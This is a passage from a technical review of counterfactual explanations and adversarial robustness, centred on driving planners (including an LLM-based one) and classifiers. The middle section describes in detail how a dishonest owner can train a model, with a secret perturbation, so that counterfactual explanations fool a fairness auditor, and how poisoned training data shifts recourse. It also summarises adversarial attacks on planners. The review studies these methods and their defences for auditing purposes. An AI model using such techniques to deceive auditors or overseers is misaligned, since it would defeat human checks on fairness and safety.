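Peng and colleagues had scored their model's reasoning at 97.2 out of 100 by comparing it with reasons that fixed rules generated. Those rules list lateral velocity only above 1.5 km/h, so leaving out a lateral velocity of 1.29 km/h counted as correct, even though that value changed the decision.

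Cardiel and colleagues call the model's reliance on lateral velocity a shortcut that overrides safety. This reliance is sensible for prediction, the task the model was designed for, because a vehicle drifting to the right is probably changing lanes. It becomes a fault when the model is used for planning, since a slight drift is a poor reason to move into an occupied lane. The counterfactuals seem to have identified a real influence, but the problem may come from using a prediction model as a planner.

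The choice of scenes may also exaggerate this influence, because in all of them the driver did something the planner hadn't predicted. The planner may have missed many of the moves to the right because the vehicle had hardly begun to drift, in which case adding some drift is an obvious way to change its answer. In other scenes, its answer might depend more on something else.

Checking the planner on unedited data would help. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses real examples that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the model still predicts the label associated with the cue unusually often, it probably relies on the cue. For this planner, the equivalent examples would be recorded vehicles that drifted right but stayed in their lane.

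### Retraining without the suspected shortcut

Cardiel's team retrained the Llama3 planner on descriptions without lateral velocity and acceleration, and again on descriptions without any velocity or acceleration. They tested each version on the 24,000 validation scenes.

| Information removed | Collisions | Lane-change score (macro F1) | Forward position error (m) | Sideways position error (m) |
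|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 753 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Lateral velocity and acceleration | 736 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| All velocity and acceleration | 631 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 |

The drop from 753 to 736 shows very little. The difference is 17, or 2.3%, and a count of this size would typically vary by about 27 from one sample of scenes to another. Using the same scenes for both planners makes the comparison more precise than that. But training the same planner twice could also produce slightly different counts, and the paper gives only one count for each version. The sideways error rose by about a quarter, while the forward error fell.

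The effect may also be small because the retrained planner could work out the lateral velocity from the vehicle's recent positions, if it still received them.

The drop to 631 is much harder to attribute to chance, but forward error almost doubled. The drop is also little evidence about the effect of lateral velocity, because this version lacked the forward speed as well. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean better driving either, since the human drivers' paths counted as potential collisions in 809 of these scenes, more than for any of the planners. A planner could therefore reduce its count by failing to predict some of the lane changes that people made.

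Removing lateral velocity from the inputs is a crude fix, since it may be useful in other situations. Another option is to add counterfactuals to the training data. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual "false" if it changes the prediction by altering something that doesn't determine the right answer. Such a counterfactual reveals the shortcut, and training on it with its correct label can also teach the model to stop using that shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers, and the one that retrains on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective.

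In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on plausible counterfactuals labelled with the incorrect class that each had induced, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with adversarial images. The classifiers still labelled ordinary inputs accurately and relied less on spurious correlations.

None of these methods has an obvious equivalent for DRIV-EX's lateral-velocity edits, because someone would first have to decide what a vehicle already drifting right at 4 km/h should do. The planted shortcuts would make a better test. An engineer could retrain the digit planner on its own counterfactuals, labelled with the original manoeuvre, and test it on scenes where the digits don't predict the manoeuvre. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests corrections to image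 classifiers this way, with planted links that hold for 98% or 100% of the training images but not in the test set.

### Whether each edit is an attack or an explanation

By Freiesleben's criterion, a small edit is adversarial if the planner's new output is wrong for the edited scene. The output is wrong in the example with two changed speeds, because the truck would take almost ten seconds to reach the one ahead and could safely have stayed in its lane for the four seconds of the plan. The edit is therefore an attack, but it also shows that the planner's decision depended on those two speeds.

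For Llama3, 42 of the 46 successful edits led to a collision. The other four changed the manoeuvre but caused no collision, so they may be counterfactuals without being adversarial. An edited speed can change which manoeuvre is right. If the truck ahead were much slower, for instance, moving left might be better.

Judging the planner against the human driver gives the opposite answer. The desired manoeuvre was always the one the driver had made, so by that standard the original plan was wrong and the edit corrected it. But the driver responded to the original traffic and might have acted differently at the edited speeds. The collision test at least applies to the edited scene, although its result depends on what the other vehicles are assumed to do, and a real driver in the next lane might brake.

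Cardiel and colleagues acknowledge that their method could in theory help someone construct attacks, but argue that engineers have to find such weaknesses before they can defend against them. An attacker would need white-box access to the planner to run the search. Some of the results would then be easy to use on the road. For example, any driver could slow down to 93 km/h beside a truck. Changing the lateral velocity that the truck reports for itself would require access to its software or sensors.

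DRIV-EX also works only on text, and the researchers name images as the next step. Its edits are easy to read largely because the input is. A Llama3 description has about 33 tokens that the search may change, and each has a fixed meaning, such as the lateral velocity or the type of vehicle. These fixed meanings also allowed the researchers to count changes across scenes and notice lateral velocity. They warn that combining counterfactuals this way may not work for free-form text, and a camera image has no fixed position for a brake light or a lane line either.

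## Counterfactual explanations that mislead

DRIV-EX's edits are easy to read, but a readable explanation can still give a false impression of a model. The result of a counterfactual search depends on the decision boundary around the original input, where there may be no training data, and on how well the search works. A good search will return a nearby blind spot if there is one, just as an attack would. A poor search may get stuck further away and return a much larger change than necessary. A dishonest model owner can use either problem to hide something.

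Most of the evidence that counterfactual explanations can mislead comes from tables of personal data, such as incomes, debts and criminal records, and less comes from images. Goldwasser and Hooker note that standard gradient searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples. In tests by Bender's team, most of the changes that the counterfactual method ACE made to images of tumour tissue failed on a retrained copy of the classifier. Driving studies have found several different counterfactuals for a single scene, but the main experiments on deliberate deception use tables.

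### A model trained to look fair

Researchers use the term "recourse" for the change that a rejected applicant should make according to a counterfactual, and they measure it as a distance from the applicant's current data. An auditor can compare the average distance for men and women. If women have to change much more, the model may be treating them unfairly.

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed how a dishonest lender could pass this check. The lender trains the model together with a small perturbation δ, which is the same for everyone. When the search starts from a man's real data, it finds a counterfactual about as far away as it does for women. When it starts from his data plus δ, it finds a much closer one. In one example, δ changed a man's age by half a year. The auditor runs the ordinary search and finds similar distances for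 men and women, while the lender adds δ for the men it wants to favour.

Training has two stages:

1. Choose the model's weights and δ together to minimise L + E[(f(x + δ) − 1)²] + E[d(x, x + δ)].
2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights to minimise L + E[d(x, A(x + δ))] + G².

L is the ordinary prediction loss, f is the model's probability of a good outcome, and d is distance. A(x) is the counterfactual the search returns when started from x. E is an average over rejected members of the favoured group, and G is the difference between the two groups' average distances from x to A(x) in an ordinary search.

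Stage 1 keeps δ small and trains the model to accept favoured applicants once the lender adds δ. δ is therefore a universal perturbation, like those that attackers added to every frame of a drive, but here the owner trains the model to respond to it. Stage 2 preserves this easy route to acceptance while making the groups look equal to the auditor.

The team used two datasets. Communities and Crime describes American communities with 99 features, and the model predicts violent crime. The favoured group was communities without a black majority. German Credit describes loan applicants, and the favoured group was men. For this dataset, the search could change seven numerical features. The team trained a neural network on each dataset against each of four search methods: Wachter's, a sparser version of it, one guided by prototypes (typical examples), and DiCE, which normally returns several counterfactuals.

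| Data and search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, favoured group | Cost, favoured group with δ | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1× |
| Crime, sparse Wachter | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3× |
| Crime, prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6× |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5× |
| Credit, Wachter | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.8× |
| Credit, sparse Wachter | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 2.0× |
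| Credit, prototypes | 10.5 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 2.2× |
| Credit, DiCE | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.0× |

The twentyfold reduction is an outlier, but even a twofold one matters to an applicant. Some of the credit figures are inconsistent. For example, the printed costs for prototypes differ by 3.5 between the groups, but the paper gives the gap as 0.06. The manipulated models were also up to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, although the paper reports no loss of accuracy.

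The distances with δ are still measured from the applicant's real data, so a counterfactual at a distance of 1.8 existed all along. The ordinary search missed it and returned one at 35.3. The auditor sees a change that would have worked, but not the smallest one. Checking whether the counterfactuals look realistic wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those from the manipulated models were about as realistic as those from ordinary models.

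Slack's team tested three defences, using Wachter's method on the crime data. The most effective was to start the search from a different place. Starting from the average of the accepted cases still left a 16.9-fold reduction, a random starting point left a 4.3-fold reduction, and adding random noise to the original data before searching left only a 1.2-fold reduction. With this last defence, accuracy fell to 75.3%. The loss must have come from training a new model to deceive that search, because an auditor's choice of starting point can't change the accuracy of an existing model. The dishonest owner therefore bears the loss, although the paper attributes it to the defence.

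The other defences restricted the search or the model. As the researchers cut the features available to the search from 99 to 59, the counterfactuals that needed only small changes disappeared, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was also much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

The method assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether it would work against a different one. It would also be harder to apply to camera images, because stage 2 inverts a matrix with one row and one column for every input value. For the photographs in the STEEX study, that matrix would have about 155 billion entries. Slack and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal when there are many features, but they tested the method only on tabular data.

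A manipulator may not need to control the training. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead add a few misleading examples to the training data. They find the closest counterfactuals for inputs near the decision boundary and add points at or just beyond them, labelled with the original class. Training on the enlarged dataset moves the boundary away from those inputs, so recourse requires larger changes. They prove that one such point increases the change needed for a chosen input if the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example.

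An engineer can retrain a planner on its own counterfactuals, labelled with the original manoeuvre. This repairs the planner if the original manoeuvre is right for the edited scenes. Otherwise, the wrong labels poison the training data.

### Counterfactuals with no training example behind them

A counterfactual search can also mislead when no one has tampered with it. A classifier's labels are unreliable for inputs unlike its training data, and it may assign the target label more or less arbitrarily to a small region of such inputs. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a region unjustified.

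They call a counterfactual e justified if the model correctly labels some training example a, gives e the same label, and keeps giving that label along some continuous path from e to a. A computer can't check every point on a path, so the practical test looks for a chain of points from e to a, each less than ε from the next, and requires that the model give them all the same label.

To measure how common unjustified regions are, the researchers did the following for each input x:

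1. Find the closest correctly labelled training example of another class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and label them with the model.
3. Link points of the target class that are within ε of each other, where ε is the largest distance from any random point to its nearest neighbour.
4. Check whether each linked group contains a training example. If not, extend the search outwards until the group either connects to one or stops growing.

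They tested random forests of 200 decision trees on four small datasets, and a support vector machine on one of them.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with an unjustified region nearby (%) | Average unjustified share of nearby target-class points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41 | 0.05 |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37 | 7.0 |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63 | 16.0 |
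| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29 | 6.1 |
| Criminal recidivism, random forest | 81 | 26.6 |

The 81% for recidivism is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any input with even a small unjustified region nearby. The team also ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, those where at least a quarter of the nearby target-class points were unjustified. For recidivism, only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals were unjustified. The worst result was 37%, for iris flowers, but it is hard to interpret because the average unjustified share for iris was 0.05%, which suggests that few if any inputs were at high risk.

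The test would be difficult to use on camera images, because random points almost never land in the small regions where Szegedy's team found adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues leave high-dimensional data to future work. A written traffic description with about 33 editable tokens would be a more realistic place to start.

Passing the test doesn't show that a counterfactual is meaningful either. In the brake-light example, the policy adds up weighted pixels, so if it labels two images "keep going", it gives the same label to every image on the straight line between them. The invisible L∞ pattern is therefore justified as long as the training data include one correctly labelled "keep going" image. Laugel's team mentions early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples tend to pass.

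An unjustified counterfactual is poor advice for a loan applicant because no real case supports it. It is still useful to an engineer, because it accurately describes how the model behaves and identifies a fault. It misleads the engineer only if they assume that the model learned this behaviour from its training data.

### Three kinds of instability

A slightly different input, a retrained model, or a different random starting point for the search can each change a counterfactual explanation. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, has categories for changes to the input and the model, but none for the search's random start. An auditor should test for each separately, because changing only the random start tests the search while the model stays the same.

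#### A slightly different input

Suppose a policy uses two numbers between 0 and 1, the closeness of the car ahead and the brightness of its brake light. It brakes only if both are above 0.5. In one frame, brightness is 0.80 and closeness is 0.81. The smallest change that stops the braking lowers brightness by 0.30, so the explanation is that the policy braked because the light was on. In the next frame, brightness is 0.81 and closeness is 0.80. Now the smallest change lowers closeness by 0.30, so the explanation is that the policy braked because the car was near.

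The two frames are 0.014 apart in L2 distance, but their counterfactuals, (0.50, 0.81) and (0.81, 0.50), are 0.44 apart. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures this instability as the average distance between the counterfactual for an input and those for slightly altered copies of it.

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, argue that this measure attributes to the search differences that come from the shape of the boundary. They compare a strong score and a weak score. If C(x) is the counterfactual for x, and y is an input close to x, the strong score is based on d(C(x), C(y)), the distance between the two counterfactuals. The weak score is based on |d(x, C(x)) − d(y, C(y))|, the difference between each input's distance to its own counterfactual. Both scores sum these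 values over the inputs around x and give more weight to closer ones.

In the example, the strong comparison gives 0.44, while the weak one gives zero because both changes have the same size, 0.30. The weak score suits an applicant who mainly wants to know how much effort is needed. It is less useful to an engineer, who would want to know that the explanation had switched from the brake light to the distance.

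Their main theorem connects the weak score to learning. If a training method gets close to the best possible classifier, the average weak score also gets close to the one that classifier would have. This requires a limit on noise in the data and a smooth decision boundary. If the trained classifier's error exceeds the best possible error by less than ε, the gap between the scores is, with high probability, at most proportional to

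ε^(κγ/(γ + l))

where γ measures the smoothness of the boundary, l is one less than the number of input values, and κ is a constant. The theorem doesn't show that the best classifier has stable explanations. It also provides almost no information about images. With 393,216 pixel values and γ = 2, the exponent is about 0.000005κ, so unless κ is enormous, even an ε of 0.01 gives a result very close to 1.

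Xu and Wu also tried a practical method on four tables of personal data. If an input had an unstable explanation, they replaced it with a nearly identical input that passed a stability threshold. The weak score improved in all 16 comparisons, for example from 2.73 to 1.37 for DiCE on one set of loan data, but it was bound to improve because the method only returns explanations that pass the threshold. The cost of the counterfactuals rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

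Stability isn't always desirable. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) points out that some users want explanations to reflect small changes in the input. Each brake-light explanation is correct for its own frame, so reporting both changes, at 0.30 and 0.31, would be more informative than forcing the search to return the same change for both frames.

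#### A retrained model

If retraining moves the brightness threshold in the example from 0.50 to 0.48, the first counterfactual stops working, because the new policy still brakes at 0.50. The closest counterfactual always lies at the boundary, so even a small shift can invalidate it. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) notes that a realistic counterfactual, one that lies among real data, can still be close enough to the boundary to fail after retraining.

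*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) sets a more precise goal, which is to find a counterfactual that keeps its label with at least a chosen probability when the model changes. The user specifies what may change, such as the random seed, the training settings or the data. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) lists other remedies, including adding counterfactuals to the training data.

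A counterfactual that still works after retraining usually has to go further past the boundary. Lowering brightness to 0.45 would still work if the threshold shifted by almost 0.05, but it would overstate the change needed by a sixth. The larger change may be worthwhile for a loan applicant who will reapply next year, after the bank has updated its model. An engineer also needs to see the changes that work only on the current weights.

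#### A different random start

Researchers disagree about whether explanations change more when the model is retrained or when the explanation method starts from a different random seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared the two on data from four online courses, with 100 students per course. Feature importance changed a lot when the model was trained with five different seeds, but much less when the explanation method was run with five different seeds, and hardly at all in two of the courses.

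Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found the opposite with a random forest that predicts income. Changing the seed of the counterfactual search affected the average number of changed features more than changing the seed of the model did. They used a version of DiCE that replaces one feature with a value from another person's record, then two, and so on, and stops at the first change that alters the prediction. Its answer depends heavily on which replacements it happens to try.

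The two results can both be right because they come from different search methods. To find out which applies, an auditor could first repeat the search on one fixed model and measure how much the counterfactuals vary. Only variation beyond that level is evidence that retraining has an effect.

### What an auditor of a driving model could do

If a search can find many valid counterfactuals, whoever runs it can choose which one to show. Hinns and colleagues define a cherry-picked explanation as one that isn't the best available by the provider's real criterion, and they tested how easily an auditor could detect one. In their test, the provider ran DiCE with ten seeds and hid counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model and the seeds.

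When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that closer ones existed. When it claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest features, none of the first ten cases revealed a problem, and only 8 of the first 100 did. A random sample of ten from those 100 would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

Without the seeds, detection is even harder. The team compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned changes to sensitive features and one that allowed them. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so hiding information made the explanations look better. In driving, a supplier could likewise show an OCTET counterfactual with a double line on the road and leave out one with green gleams on the buildings.

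The simplest check on a counterfactual explanation is to repeat the search for it from several starting points, with a little noise added to the scene, since noise was the best defence in Slack's tests. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the seeds in advance so that the provider can't choose them afterwards. Mądry's team repeated its attack from many random starts. STEEX, OCTET and DRIV-EX instead start from the original scene's latent code or text, and their main results don't show how much the explanation depends on that starting point.

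Researchers have partly tried varying the distance. Jeanneret and colleagues ran ACE on street scenes with both L1 and L2 distances but didn't check whether the two versions changed the same parts of the scene. Zemni and colleagues plotted OCTET's success rate at several distances from the original photograph, and for the "left" decision it ranged from about 80% to almost 100%. An auditor could also include an ordinary attack without a generative filter, since Pawelczyk's team found that attacks and explanation methods of the same type often give similar results on tabular data.

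The auditor should then report the spread of answers. For the two-number policy, the auditor might report that 12 of 20 searches dimmed the light and eight moved the car away, with smallest changes of 0.30 and 0.31 respectively. Jacob and colleagues expected a driving decision to have many such alternatives and warned that the user would have to sort through them. OCTET's separate searches on the parked cars, the yellow car and the road came closest to showing a spread for one scene. Cardiel and colleagues noticed lateral velocity by counting changes across many scenes.

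Testing explanations on held-out scenes has the best track record in driving, based on the OCTET user study and GIFT, the rule-testing method from Zablocki and colleagues. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the idea for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system finds unexpected behaviour, investigates it by editing the prompt, and produces thousands of explanations along with the results of those edits. They also test whether common explanation methods help an AI agent predict how a model will respond to such edits.

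A fair test on held-out scenes needs a baseline. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial images with planted biases. Counterfactuals helped people find the strongest bias, but the paper challenges researchers to beat a simple method that shows only the model's outputs. OCTET's comparison group provided a similar baseline, though its photographs weren't arranged to make patterns easier to see.

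Users can ask a planner that uses language what would have changed its decision, but its answer may be unreliable. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested such explanations in language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The changes the models suggested usually did alter their answers but weren't necessarily minimal, so the researchers judged the explanations unreliable. Manalu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the reasons that driving models state.

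All of these checks require access to the model. An auditor who can submit scenes and see the outputs can repeat a black-box search and test held-out scenes, but someone who receives only finished explanations can do very little. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable in that situation if the provider could have used any model and any method. Even an auditor who reproduces every disclosed run can't rule out that the provider ran others without disclosing them.

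## Whether robust training makes the smallest change readable

Auditors have to work with a driving model as it is, but the engineers who build it could train it to be easier to explain. If training kept a policy's output from changing under any perturbation too faint for people to see, the smallest change that still altered the output would have to be visible. An ordinary attack, without a generator or filter, would then produce an image that a person could examine for clues about the policy's decision.

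This argument guarantees only a visible change. People may still be unable to make sense of it, as the brake-light policy shows.

### The brake-light policy with smaller background weights

Suppose training shrinks the weights of the 30,000 background pixels and leaves the weight of each of the 40 lamp pixels at 0.02. A constant added to the score keeps it at 0.3 for the same image. The table shows how much each pixel has to change to stop the braking.

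| Size of background weights | L∞: every pixel | L2: background pixel | L2: lamp pixel | L1: lamp pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (original) | 0.0097 | 0.0065 | 0.13 | 0.375 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.0018 | 0.37 | 0.375 |
| 0.00001 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.375 (lamp only) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The L1 solution stays the same throughout, because darkening the lamp already lowered the score with the smallest total change. The L2 solution soon becomes readable. When the background weights are a tenth of their original size, the lamp darkens by 94 grey levels, while each background pixel changes by about half a level, too little to see.

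The L∞ solution becomes visible long before it becomes readable. Every pixel changes by 20 grey levels in the second row and by 70 in the third, so light and dark specks cover the whole scene. L∞ doesn't penalise changing more pixels, so the search can leave the scenery unchanged only where the weight is exactly zero. The choice of distance therefore still matters after robust training.

### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

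The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which looks for the model weights θ that minimise

E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over perturbations δ no larger than ε

Here x is a training image, y its correct output, f_θ the model and L the loss. Each training step first runs an attack on a batch of images to find perturbations that increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method for the attack, and Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. Running an attack before every update makes training much slower.

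For the brake-light policy, the worst L∞ perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The background accounts for 30 of the 30.8 units in that sum, so robust training can reduce the drop most by shrinking the background weights. The policy then loses any information in those pixels about when to brake.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to show that such a loss can be unavoidable. Each case has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak features that each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 30,000 and η = 0.0173, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or about 0.035, reverses that average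 and cuts accuracy to below 1%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better both on ordinary cases and under attack. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier errs on a fraction e of ordinary cases, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most e · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The lamp resembles the strong feature and the scenery the weak ones.

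Two papers dispute how much the example proves. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In the case it considers, the strong feature already points to the wrong label, so when the attacker reverses a weak feature as well, the "wrong" label becomes more probable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. In standard datasets, images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the paper attributes the trade-off to current training methods. Either way, an engineer using those methods should expect to lose some accuracy.

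### Early evidence from image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues also noticed that an attack on a robust classifier tends to add recognisable features of the wrong class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this to edit images. They trained classifiers adversarially, then used projected gradient descent to change images so that a chosen class scored higher. The edited images came to resemble that class, for example by gaining a zebra's stripes. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the same search on an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible and meaningless changes.

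This is good evidence that a robust classifier's gradient points towards things people recognise, but weaker evidence about the smallest change, because Santurkar's team maximised the class score within a limit on the size of the change and didn't stop when the label changed. The robust model they used to generate pictures of 1,000 kinds of object was also only 45% accurate.

With one of their classifiers, trained against L∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras, the search altered the background instead of the animal. They regard this as a failure, which it is if the goal is a picture of a zebra. As an explanation, though, it may be the most useful result in the paper, because it suggests that the classifier relied on the surroundings.

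### Measuring plausibility

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) inspected counterfactual images and found that those for robust classifiers showed features of the target class more clearly. *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, instead measures a counterfactual's implausibility, defined as its average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the target class.

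Senthilkumar trained small networks on handwritten digits and on two-class tabular data about Californian housing. Some had ordinary training, and others were trained against projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The counterfactual search stopped either as soon as the target class's probability rose above 0.5 or much later, when the gradient had almost vanished. The early stop shows what separates the classes, and the late stop shows what the network has learned as a typical member of the target class. The table omits the weakest attack, which had a budget of 0.05.

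| Data and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility beyond boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 98.1 | 0.2 | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | 98.4 | 29.8 | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 96.9 | 65.3 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7 | 21.7 | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, ε = 0.1 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 1.224 | 2.884 |
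| Housing, ε = 0.3 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 1.196 | 2.762 |

The strongest training made counterfactuals beyond the decision boundary 43% less implausible for digits but 17% more implausible for housing records. Senthilkumar suggests that training on perturbed housing records moved the network's representation of a typical case away from the real data. A small perturbation that would leave a digit recognisable can turn one housing record into a quite different one.

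The hypothesis about the smallest change concerns the results at the boundary. There, robust training improved the results for both datasets, by about 29% for housing but only 6% for digits. The larger improvement for digits came from searches that had gone well past the smallest change. Being close to real examples is also not the same as being readable, and nobody asked people to interpret the images.

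Altmeyer and colleagues, two of whom supervised that thesis, went further and made plausibility part of the training. Their method, counterfactual training, computes counterfactuals as the model learns and adds two main terms to the usual loss:

- One term raises the model's score for a real example of the target class and lowers its score for the counterfactual. This penalises the model for accepting counterfactuals that look unlike real examples.
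- The other reuses an unfinished counterfactual, taken from the search while every feature is still within a budget ε of its original value. The model learns to keep giving it the original label.

They tested small networks on four artificial datasets, four tables of census, housing and credit data, and handwritten digits. Implausibility fell by 16% on average compared with ordinary training. It fell by 59% for one artificial dataset, about 10% for the housing data and both credit tables, and 6% for digits. It did not change significantly for the census data or another artificial dataset. A second measure, which compares whole groups of counterfactuals with real data, fell by 25% on average, but its result for digits was too uncertain to interpret.

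Robustness to attacks improved greatly on the real datasets, and accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially on only one of them. When the researchers removed the plausibility term but kept the adversarial one, implausibility still fell in most cases, though less consistently. That supports the hypothesis, because the adversarial term never compares a counterfactual with real data.

The results on digits also suggest that robust training prevents small changes from altering a model's output. When some pixels had to stay fixed, counterfactuals for the new model required changes 35% larger than those for the ordinary model. Altmeyer's team attributes this difference to the ordinary model's vulnerability to small adversarial changes.

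The comparison favours counterfactual training because the main results use the same search method for training and testing, and include only searches that reached the target class. For the census data, the share of searches that reached it fell from 99% to 68%. Counterfactual training also needs separate classes, so it could apply to a policy that chooses a manoeuvre but not directly to one that outputs a steering angle.

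### Robustness to the wrong changes

A robust model resists only the kinds of change its training covered. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that training on low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across an image, did not improve performance on high-frequency ones. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) adds that adversarial training can overfit, so robustness doesn't carry over to new images. If a model is robust only to the attack used in training, the smallest change may be another invisible pattern that this attack didn't produce.

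Training can also remove a response the model needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) warns that robustness to changes in illumination can leave vision-language-action models blind to colour. A colour-blind driving policy would have no misleading response to a green gleam on a wall, but it might not respond correctly to a green traffic light either.

Even when robust training works as intended, the readable counterfactual describes the retrained model. If the original model is still driving the cars, it may rely on patterns that the retrained one has learned to ignore. An engineer who shrinks the background weights in the brake-light policy learns that the new policy depends on the lamp, but the old policy can still fail because of the scenery. This problem disappears if the company deploys the robust model. Otherwise, a method like ACE, which needs no retraining, at least searches for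 a counterfactual for the original model.

### Robust training for driving policies

End-to-end planners are harder to train this way because they contain several connected modules. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their work as the first adversarial training for such planners. They perturbed both the camera images and the signals that pass between the modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning. They chose all the perturbations to raise the modules' combined loss, and during training they adjusted the weight of each module's loss so that none dominated.

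They retrained two planners, UniAD and VAD, from the published versions. One pass through the data took a day for UniAD, and they stopped after three passes. They then attacked the planners with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51 grey levels, which anyone could see. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded trajectories over three seconds. AutoAttack is a combination of several strong attacks.

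| Planner | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, retrained | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD, retrained | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

The trade-off looks reasonable for UniAD, since retraining added 0.2 metres of error in normal use but removed about 0.7 metres under attack. It looks poor for VAD, because the retrained planner had a larger error without any attack than the original planner had under projected gradient descent. That attack even reduced the retrained planner's error, which is possible because it raised the combined loss and not the planning error alone. This reduction makes the benefit of retraining VAD hard to judge.

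Trajectory error is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving, so the team also ran both planners in CARLA with a universal perturbation. UniAD's driving score fell from 39.4 to 37.9 under attack, and retraining brought it back to 38.9. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. For the retrained VAD under attack, the paper's table gives a score of 35.4, which would be an almost full recovery, but its text gives 26.9, which would be almost none.

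Several projects train planners against dangerous traffic instead of altered pixels. *RiskStage* (2026) creates dangerous versions of recorded scenes. Fine-tuning three end-to-end planners on them could reduce collisions in both the dangerous and original scenes, and it improved driving in a closed-loop simulator. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the program that controls the hostile traffic keeps learning while the driving policy trains against it. Anyone can understand a change such as a car cutting in, so these methods need no further step to make it readable. But they don't train a policy to ignore faint patterns in its camera images.

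For policies that learn by reinforcement, a more direct approach is to require smoothness, meaning that similar observations lead to similar actions. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) maximises the driving reward subject to

E [ D(π(s), π(s + δ)) ] ≤ ε

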